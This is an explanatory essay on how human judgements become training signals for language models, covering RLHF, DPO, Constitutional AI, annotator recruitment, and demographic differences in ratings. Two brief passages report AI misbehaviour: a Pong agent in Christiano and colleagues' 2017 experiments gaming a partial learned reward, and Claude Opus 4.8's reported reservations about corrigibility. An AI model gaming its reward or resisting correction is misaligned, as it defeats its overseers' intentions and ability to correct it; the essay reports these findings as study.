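# Human feedback and lived experience as training signals for AI values

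## How do human judgements become a training signal?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of existing text. They then adjust it to answer questions, decline some requests and use a particular tone, and they rely on human judgement for much of this stage. A person reads the model's output and picks the better of two answers, gives a mark or rewrites the text. A training procedure converts this feedback into a training signal, which is any information that developers use to make some outputs more likely than others. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

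Developers ask for judgements because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can define it. The judgements come from five main sources. Companies pay annotators to rate, compare or write model outputs. They sometimes consult people with first-hand experience of a subject, such as disabled people judging answers about disability. Developers also draw on records of judgements that people made for their own purposes, such as a community's verdicts on who behaved badly in a quarrel. Users react to answers as they chat, with a thumbs-up, a complaint or a rephrased question. And some projects bring groups together to deliberate, weighing reasons and each other's views before they give a verdict. Although feedback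 is widely used, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), who surveyed 95 papers for *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, found it still unclear how to collect it efficiently and without bias, especially where preferences are highly subjective.

### One prompt through the pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The warm reply calls the panic normal, suggests a single practice run and tells the user to get some rest. The blunt one tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The advice is nearly the same in both, so anyone who prefers one to the other is making a small value judgement about how to treat a frightened person.

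A model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict existing text, might well produce neither reply. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about a governor, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model trained further after pretraining, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

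Developers begin that later training with supervised examples. The standard recipe goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. This dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. The model still learns to predict the next word, but now on text written as helpful replies.

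Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt and a contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers at a time, because a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair enters the dataset as a prompt, a winner and a loser, without the contractor's reasons. For the nervous speaker, the warm reply might win over the blunt one.

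The developers train a reward model on these pairs. It starts as a copy of the language model, with the last layer changed so that it outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. Once it can predict which answers people will favour, it can score answers that no person has read. In the final stage, the language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this stage, without any human labels.

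The design is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. After 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips, a task that had no scoring rule. The researchers also found that a learned reward can go wrong. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The agent was maximising a reward that captured only part of what people wanted.

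The gains were large for language models. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no training on human feedback. These contractors were much like the ones who had supplied the training data, so the result shows that the method produces answers such people prefer. It doesn't show that they were the right people to train the model to please, and Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that they were.

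### The arithmetic of a preference

To turn choices into scores, both teams used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a probability of one half of being preferred. As the gap widens, the probability that the answer with the higher reward is preferred rises towards 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

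Suppose the warm reply (A) beats the blunt reply (B) in 73 of 100 comparisons. Putting 0.73 on the left of the formula and solving gives a reward gap of ln(73/27), or about 0.99. The votes determine only this gap. Rewards of 0.99 and 0 fit them exactly as well as 5.99 and 5, so a single reward does not show whether an answer is good. Gaps also add up, so if the blunt reply beat a rude one by 73 to 27, the formula would predict that the warm reply beats the rude one about 88 times in 100, even though nobody had compared those two.

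The fitted gap is 0.99 whether the 27 dissenting votes are slips or come from people who like bluntness. Christiano and colleagues made some allowance for slips by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. On that assumption, the same votes imply a gap of about 1.13.

Real datasets don't have 100 votes on each pair. In the InstructGPT data, most comparisons came from only one contractor each, to save money. The reward model has to generalise from one pair to similar ones, so 0.99 is the value a perfectly flexible model would reach with enough votes. Training penalises the reward model for giving a low probability to the choice a person made, and the penalty grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. The result is a fairly rough predictor. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, the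 models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time.

The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the supervised model, and β sets the price of moving. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it has seen. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution: the ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

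The choice of β, which annotators never see, can turn a moderate majority among them into near-uniform behaviour in the model. Suppose the supervised model was equally likely to give the warm reply and the blunt one. With β at 1, a reward gap of 0.99 multiplies the odds of the warm reply by 2.7, so the trained model chooses between the two replies in the proportion 73 to 27, matching the voters. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 21,000 and the blunt reply all but disappears. Actual training stops short of this ideal but shifts the model in the same direction, and Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the reward can grow large in this way.

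### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this exact solution. If each reward leads to a known ideal model, the relation also runs backwards, and one can read the reward off the model:

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

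The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula then expresses the probability of the human choice using only the language model's own probabilities. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than the older method at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

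DPO simplifies the engineering but uses the same human judgements. For the 73 to 27 vote between the warm and blunt replies, the training target is the same gap of 0.99.

According to Lambert, DPO caught on in late 2023, once open-model developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Training on preferences, by either route, is now one of three parts of post-training. The others are training on supervised examples and the newest part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, say to a mathematics problem, and no person needs to judge it. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models. But no program can check whether a reply to a nervous speaker was kind, and Lambert says preference training mostly handles matters of manner and style.

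Developers can also use AI feedback, in which a model replaces the person doing the comparing and usually judges against written principles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that early studies found AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. Human judgement still enters through the people who chose the principles and the human writing from which the judging model learned what the words mean.

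### What each kind of feedback keeps

People can give feedback in ways other than choosing between two answers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally treats every kind of feedback as a choice and distinguishes the kinds by what the person chooses from. A person making a comparison chooses between two options, a person giving a rating chooses a number for one piece of behaviour, and a person giving a demonstration chooses from everything they could have done.

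A demonstration for the nervous speaker is a reply that the annotator writes from scratch. It specifies wording, order and tone, and it can contain things the model would never have produced. But it doesn't show which other replies would have worked equally well or how bad the worse ones are, and it can be no better than the annotator's skill allows. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that people can judge but can't demonstrate, such as steering a robot through a backflip.

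Comparisons avoid that limit but record only which option the annotator preferred, not by how much or whether either was good. An annotator who finds the warm reply slightly nicer and one who finds the blunt reply cruel make the same choice. In the 2017 experiments, people could also mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. The researchers counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and excluded the pairs marked impossible to compare.

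A graded rating can show that both replies are poor. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they asked people to rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and to flag faults such as harmful advice. The weakness of such a scale is that one person's 5 may be another's 6. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both forms using feedback from a program, which removes human inconsistency. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither was reliably better on the Atari games.

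In a written correction, the annotator edits the blunt reply, perhaps deleting the order to stop overthinking. The edit identifies the fault more precisely than any score, but it doesn't show whether the unchanged sentences were good or merely tolerable. The edited reply also tends to stay close to the draft. A developer may train on the correction by treating the edited version as preferred to the original, which turns the correction back into a comparison.

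*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less doubt about the underlying reward than either demonstrations or corrections do. The proof is for an agent that acts in a sequence of steps, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It relies on being able to compare any two courses of action, including ones with different starting points. Annotators of chat models normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so only part of the advantage carries over.

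### What a rating expresses

An annotator's click can reflect what she likes, what she thinks is right, or what her instructions say, but all of this treats it as a plain fact about what she prefers. Suppose she likes blunt advice herself, believes that a panicking stranger needs a warm reply, and has been told to favour short answers. She will click on the blunt reply, which is shorter, if she goes by her own taste or the instructions, and on the warm one if she goes by what she thinks is right. The dataset will record her click but not which of these standards she used.

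The philosopher Coyne separates three roles an annotator might have. Under "extension", the annotator applies the designers' standards on their behalf to cases they have no time to judge, so they can overrule her whenever they disagree. Following an instruction sheet fits this role. Under "evidence", her judgement is a reason to believe something about the answer itself, such as that it is harmful, or about what her community thinks of it. Her view of what is right belongs here. Under "authority", her choice counts because she belongs to a representative group with standing to decide. What she merely wants could carry weight in that role, or as one response in a poll, but Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by holding the job.

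The wording of a task pushes annotators towards one role or another. Asking which answer best fits company policy invites extension, while asking whether a statement is true, given what the annotator knows, invites evidence. Many instructions do neither. The InstructGPT contractors had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a reader cannot tell from this whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or their own. He suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree. This is a reasonable guess, but he offers no experiment to test it.

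Ouyang and colleagues were frank about how far their own instructions shaped the data. They asked contractors to infer what the user had intended, so the judgements included guesses about what someone else wanted. Contractors were told to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The finished model also tended to hedge on simple questions, and the researchers suspected that this came from an instruction to reward epistemic humility, or openness about uncertainty. If so, the model learned to hedge from contractors who were following an instruction, though the training procedure treated their choices as preferences.

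The right way to check the data also depends on the annotators' role. When annotators apply the company's judgement on its behalf, staff can label a few cases themselves and drop annotators whose labels differ from theirs too often. But if the annotators represent the public, this check would remove the views the developer set out to collect.

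## Who gives the feedback, and how much is left for them to decide?

Most people who rate answers for AI companies are contractors or crowd workers, usually recruited through another firm. Marketplaces such as Upwork connect freelancers with clients, Amazon's Mechanical Turk offers small online tasks to registered workers, and data companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI recruit people for a developer's project. When a layperson couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, as in medicine or law, developers look for people trained in the field.

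The number of people who work on a project can overstate how many views went into it. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, got about a quarter of its data from 10 Upwork contractors and the rest from 46 Surge AI contractors. Five of these 56 people produced around half of the data. Most of the contractors had a degree, and they spent about ten minutes on each comparison.

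### The contractors behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found their 40 or so contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and chose them with a four-part test. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked model answers by quality. The researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for a score of 6 out of 7. They treated these cutoffs as soft. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

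The contractors chosen through a screening test agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening evidently didn't select for people who think alike.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their contractors were "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from Southeast Asia or the United States. The researchers also listed other influences on the data: they had written the instructions themselves, OpenAI's customers had supplied most of the prompts, and the waiting list for becoming a customer had started with OpenAI's own employees. They suggested that developers might want to give more weight to annotators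 from a minority group when text mostly affects that group. They had little chance to do this with their own data because most comparisons had only one annotator.

### What companies disclose now

Few companies still publish this much. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions, including how each company hired and prepared its annotators. Most of the useful information dated from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI disclosed nothing more about hiring annotators with GPT-4 or later models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Google's first Gemini report mentions considering gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but it's unclear whether these included preference comparisons. Alibaba's documents on its Qwen models don't describe how it chose annotators. Chalkidis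 suggests reasons besides commercial secrecy: companies have turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on data that models generate.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including the instructions they give to data workers. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall doesn't reliably show that companies became more secretive about annotators, because the index also covers many other topics, such as computing power, and the researchers had changed both the indicators and the list of companies.

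Anthropic's 2026 documents show that it still uses crowd workers but give few details about them. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms and policies, reproduces a passage on these workers from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. According to the passage, outside platforms engage workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic also commits to using platforms that believe in fair pay and safe workplaces. The passage doesn't name the platforms or say how many workers there are, which countries they are in, or what instructions they receive. The system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also has a section on crowd workers.

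### Why diversity comes last

Developers often know little about their annotators. *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarises a study in which Shivani Kapania, Alex S. Taylor and Wang surveyed 44 machine learning practitioners from universities and industry and interviewed 16. Most survey respondents accepted that the diversity of annotators affects a dataset's quality, but few acted on this when recruiting them.

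Some practitioners thought the diversity of their workforce was irrelevant because their task had a right answer. Others said they couldn't see on recruitment platforms who was doing the work, and privacy rules made it hard to ask. They also said that deadlines favored bigger datasets and better scores, and that a more varied workforce cost money. Even practitioners who wanted a varied workforce were unsure which social categories mattered for their task.

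So they relied on language and location, which a platform can filter. If a team wants people to judge jokes about wheelchair users and asks for English speakers in Britain, the filter will find people who understand the jokes, but it won't show whether any of them has used a wheelchair. The study found that practitioners rarely considered this kind of experience, or other expertise, when choosing annotators. Its sample is too small to establish how common each attitude is across the industry, and many of the projects involved tasks such as translation or labelling parts of images, which leave less room for values than rating a chatbot does. The study's account of the obstacles is more useful than a count of how many practitioners held each attitude, and it is consistent with OpenAI's legal difficulty with demographic hiring.

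### How a judgement gets narrower

Recruiting varied people doesn't guarantee varied judgements, because the work itself, starting with the instructions, pushes annotators towards the developer's view. In the final InstructGPT evaluations, contractors could put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness only if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or a loan. In borderline cases, they were told to consider which answer they would rather receive from "a customer assistant". An annotator who thinks a panicking speaker needs an old friend's bluntness must set that view aside, because a customer assistant wouldn't speak that way.

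Screening by agreement can have a stronger effect, depending on the test questions. Imagine a candidate who agrees with the researchers on 90% of ordinary items but on only 50% of items that she sees differently because of her own history. If those items make up a fifth of the test, she scores 82% and passes a 75% cutoff, but if they make up half, she scores 70% and fails. OpenAI tested candidates specifically on sensitive content, where such differences seem most likely.

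Researchers continue to check annotators after hiring them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on the same method, researchers measured an annotator's "accuracy" by how often she preferred the same summary as they did, which was about 73% of the time. Yet the researchers agreed with each other only 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, rising to about 95% when they discussed the cases. An annotator's score could therefore fall because of a comparison where a second researcher would have agreed with her. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how some teams go further and select the annotators who agree with them most as "super raters".

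Anthropic gave its crowd workers in 2022 more freedom than OpenAI gave its contractors. As Chalkidis recounts, it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement, hoping for diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd. But about two thirds of the workers were white, and all of them lived in the United States, whereas OpenAI's contractors came from a wider range of countries.

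It is unclear how far these practices change a model's values. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect the data. Their contractors still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, so the screening and instructions left them some independent judgment.

Whether the narrowing is a fault depends on what annotators are for. Of his three roles, extension, evidence and authority, Coyne assigns InstructGPT's annotators mainly to extension, which means applying the designers' standards. For that role, it makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers, and calls for diverse annotators are misplaced. If annotators provide evidence about harm, a wide range of them is valuable because people in a given situation often notice harms that outsiders miss. If they provide evidence about public opinion, the sample should match the public. For annotators to have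 authority, the group must be representative and the company must agree to be bound by the group's choices.

Coyne argues that a company cannot combine extension with authority, because choosing people for their agreement removes the independence that would give their decisions standing. He also warns of a kind of laundering, in which a company keeps control of its model's behaviour but presents it as the choice of experts or the public, so that people who never really had the power to decide seem responsible. He proposes splitting the work. The company would set the tone of answers, people with relevant knowledge would check facts, a sample of the community would judge what is offensive, and a representative body would settle how to handle political controversies. Coyne acknowledges that someone must still decide how much each signal counts when they conflict.

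### From a written principle to a trained model

The best-known form of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", which might include preferring the reply that treats a distressed person with more care. The model drafts a reply to the nervous speaker, perhaps the blunt one. The developers then prompt it to criticise the draft using the principle, and it might criticise the order to stop overthinking. Next, they prompt it to rewrite the reply without that fault. They collect many such rewrites and train the model to produce them directly, as they would train it on replies written by contractors.

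The model then writes two replies to a prompt, and a judging model compares them against a principle and estimates the probability that each is better. Developers train the reward model on these probabilities instead of annotators' choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. In the original method, the AI judge compared replies only for harmlessness, and people still compared them for helpfulness.

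A probability of 0.73 from the judging model can produce the same reward gap as 73 votes out of 100, but the votes show how people divided, while the probability is one model's confidence in its answer. If 27 people strongly prefer bluntness, their preference has no direct effect on that probability. In Coyne's terms, the developers' choice of principles is extension, and the judge's reading of a word such as "care" is a kind of evidence.

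Other companies have built related methods. *A Survey of Large Language Models* describes how OpenAI used classifiers based on GPT-4 to check whether an answer broke human-written rules, and turned the results into rewards. Chalkidis describes deliberative alignment, which trains reasoning models on selected examples of reasoning written by a model.

### Have principles replaced the raters?

Developers now set out much of what they are aiming for in written principles. Anthropic describes the later training of Claude Opus 4.7 as aiming for behaviour that "aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution". OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Chalkidis notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to follow its safety policies. Models also produce much of the training data. According to Chalkidis, documents on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen acknowledge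 that most of their data for this stage of training is model-generated.

Anthropic's workers still selected preferred answers for Opus 4.8 and tested its safety. People also choose the principles. Anthropic drew some of Claude's from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and later added one on disability rights, which Chalkidis traces to a project where members of the public helped draft principles. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain how the companies used human judgements in training, so outsiders can't tell how often a person decided what to reward and how often a model applying a principle did.

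The most obvious argument for principles is that they cost less. A developer can also apply the same wording to every case, rather than rely on 40 raters who get tired and have different ideas of harm. Critics can read a published principle and object to it, which is hardly possible with thousands of unpublished rankings. Coyne adds that when annotators merely extend the designers' judgement, the company remains clearly responsible for the result.

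The case for human raters rests partly on legitimacy. If a few employees choose principles for millions of users, they can be accused of paternalism, however good the principles are. People can also contribute information that a model lacks, such as a harm that nobody has written about yet. A model's approval of its own principles is a poor substitute for human feedback. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 "generally endorses its constitution", with some reservations about corrigibility, the willingness to accept human correction. Anthropic trains its models towards that constitution, so the endorsement is weak evidence that the principles are right, though the reservations may be more informative.

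The legitimacy argument against AI feedback is weaker than it first appears, because most human raters never had much legitimacy. If a company chose a contractor because she agreed with its researchers, and she followed its instructions, she was already applying the company's standards, so replacing her with a model mainly changes the cost. More is lost when a model replaces people who were free to judge from their own experience, provided that people with different experience judge answers differently.

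## Do people with different backgrounds judge AI answers differently?

People with different backgrounds judge some texts differently, most clearly when the text touches on their strong beliefs. But a person's age, gender or ethnicity usually does little to predict how they will rate a particular answer. Researchers have found both results in the same kind of data, sometimes in the same dataset. The early evidence comes from ratings of social media posts, and studies of chatbots came later.

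### Beliefs and identity in toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including whether they denied racial inequality and how much they valued free speech and respected tradition.

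On the anti-Black posts, beliefs predicted ratings far better than race did. People who scored higher for racist beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which means that beliefs and ratings shared about 26% of their variation. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants 3.59. In a sample that was 13% Black and 85% white, that gap accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Race made no significant difference to how racist people rated the posts.

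The belief result is partly expected. The questionnaire covered denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts dismissed anti-Black racism as not that big a deal, so some participants were declining to condemn a view they shared. The researchers also averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which reduces the effect of an occasional careless or unusual answer and makes any pattern easier to see.

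Ratings of other posts correlated with other beliefs. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. People with high scores for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call those posts racist (correlation 0.09). Ratings of swear words correlated most strongly with respect for tradition (0.25).

Sap and colleagues ran a second study that was closer to ordinary annotation, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six people assigned to each post. Beliefs were linked to ratings of anti-Black posts in the same direction as in the first study. The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in them.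 The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study. All participants in both studies lived in the United States.

### From posts to chatbots

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings for each item, too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers of raters from four ethnic groups and three age groups, and dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe. A second set of 990 conversations had 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in India and the United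 States.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets together, with 252 raters in all. They open with a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% (about 16 people) called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% (9 people) of the 25 white raters. The researchers suggest that generations of racial violence made Black raters more sensitive to it. However, they chose this case to illustrate the problem, the groups were small, and about seven Black raters did not call the conversation unsafe.

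Homan and colleagues analyzed the full data with multilevel models, which account for some raters being stricter than others and some conversations being more alarming. They found that ethnicity and gender had strong effects in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters reacted especially strongly to more harmful conversations, but only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the finding about them needs to be confirmed with a larger sample.

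Aroyo and colleagues also compared the raters' majority view with the label of a Google safety expert, and the two disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert labeled the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. Experts may notice risks that most people miss, but they also write the guidelines for raters, so they may simply have been applying the company's rules more closely.

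For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants picked their own topics and rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what makes a reply good. The researchers matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas elsewhere to represent each region about equally. The whole sample still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

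In a survey before the conversations, most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on whether it should be aligned with their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 26.

PRISM shows what people from varied backgrounds want to discuss with a chatbot and how they rate its answers. Some identity groups raised certain topics more often than other groups did, though people of many identities contributed to every topic. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' ratings could come from what they asked rather than how they judge answers.

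### What culture adds

Age, gender and ethnicity are weak indicators of which society's norms a person grew up with. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that recorded both demographics and geography. They found eight, including PRISM and the larger DICES set.

One study assigned raters to cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to self-expression. It then tested whether adding a rater's zone improved the predictions of a statistical model that already included the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. It did in six of the eight datasets.

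Adding cultural zones reduced the unexplained variation between raters, meaning differences in how strict they generally are, by only 4.6% on average. Much of that average comes from CulturalFrames, a dataset about stereotypes in AI-generated images, where the reduction was 18.5%. Raters from different cultures judged different images in that dataset, so the images may account for part of the effect. The reduction averaged about 2.7% across the other seven datasets and was 1.1% in PRISM.

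Small average effects can still change the label on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and counted an item as culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe. One such item was an angry comment about how slow the Roman Catholic Church was to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. A company that recruited raters only from secular, self-expressive countries would have labelled the comment safe.

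In most of the datasets, around 10% of items met this definition. That figure depends heavily on the cutoff, and a stricter one reduced it to about 3%. On graded scales, the researchers usually treated anything above "completely safe" as unsafe. A quadrant also needed only three raters. If all three say "unsafe", the method gives a 94% probability that most people in their quadrant would agree. Yet if only 40% of the quadrant held that view, three random raters would still all say "unsafe" about 6% of the time. Some items were therefore likely flagged by chance, and the researchers describe their result as a rough estimate.

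### How groups can differ while their members stay unpredictable

Suppose two groups of 100 people judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. If 30 people in group A and 45 in group B call it unsafe, researchers would notice the gap of 15 percentage points.

Knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their rating. "Safe" is the majority view in both groups, so it is the best guess either way, and it is right for 125 of the 200 people. The variance between the groups is 0.0056 and the variance within them is 0.229, so group membership accounts for 2.4% of the total. Two people from the same group would agree about 54% of the time, compared with about 52% for two people from different groups.

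Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. An example is concluding from the 15-point gap that a particular member of group B will object to the answer. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans to test how much group membership improves a model's predictions of individual labels. Their basic model learned from each annotator's previous labels. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned annotators to groups at random.

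Adding people's real groups did not significantly improve the basic model, and random groups did just as well. For women's labels, the scores were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones, on a 100-point measure of accuracy that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. But the basic model already had about 20 labels from each person, which may have provided the same information as their group. The comments also covered toxicity in general, and group membership might matter more for comments about that group.

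Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues' follow-up study, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), addressed the first of these problems by predicting the labels of people the model had never seen. The researchers combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety (the last from DICES), with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people in the United States. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on the texts and each annotator's age, gender, race and education. For new annotators, adding these details barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

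The same demographic details seemed to help with people whose labels the model had seen in training. Orlikowski and colleagues traced this to annotators with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits. For annotators who shared a common profile, the gain was small or absent. Giving the model an ID number for each person worked much better than giving it demographics, and adding demographics to the ID number didn't help further. These results may not hold for every task. The researchers cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers did not.

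Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) help explain such mixed results in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They measured how much of the disagreement over each text was associated with demographics in three datasets. No single characteristic accounted for more than 6.2% of it, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. People from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. These figures are close to those in the invented example.

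Demographic differences are easier to detect in averages because personal quirks cancel out. Wang and colleagues write the expected squared error in predicting the average rating of n people as

avoidable error + σ²/n

where σ² is the variation between people that their demographics can't explain. In the example above, this variation is about 40 times as large as the variation between groups when one predicts a single rating. With 100 people from each group, the unexplained part shrinks to 0.0023, less than half the variation between groups.

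Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they asked language models to predict offensiveness ratings. Telling the models about an annotator's background and having them reason about it barely affected accuracy on individuals, which rose from 58.7% to 58.8%, where guessing would score 50%. But it cut the error in predicting the population's average rating by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

Knowledge about groups explains only part of that larger gain. Without demographic information, the models overestimated consensus. For 37% of texts, they predicted that fewer than one person in ten would be offended, but this was true of only 17% of texts. With the information and the added reasoning, the predicted share fell to 26%. Describing a particular annotator apparently made the models predict more disagreement in general. The researchers also tested whether the models could predict how a group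 would react to a specific text, beyond the group's usual strictness. The best version was right less than four percentage points more often than chance.

### Why two people disagree

Group statistics don't show why people gave different ratings. In the case of the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree, one rater may have clicked "safe" without reading it, which is an error. Another may have been unsure whether to judge only the chatbot's words or the user's remark as well, which clearer instructions would have settled. A third may have read "Great!" as approval of lynching, while a fourth took it for a stock phrase from a program that had failed to recognise the reference. Finally, two raters could both read it as a stock phrase but disagree about whether such ignorance does any harm, and this is the only one of these differences that is about values.

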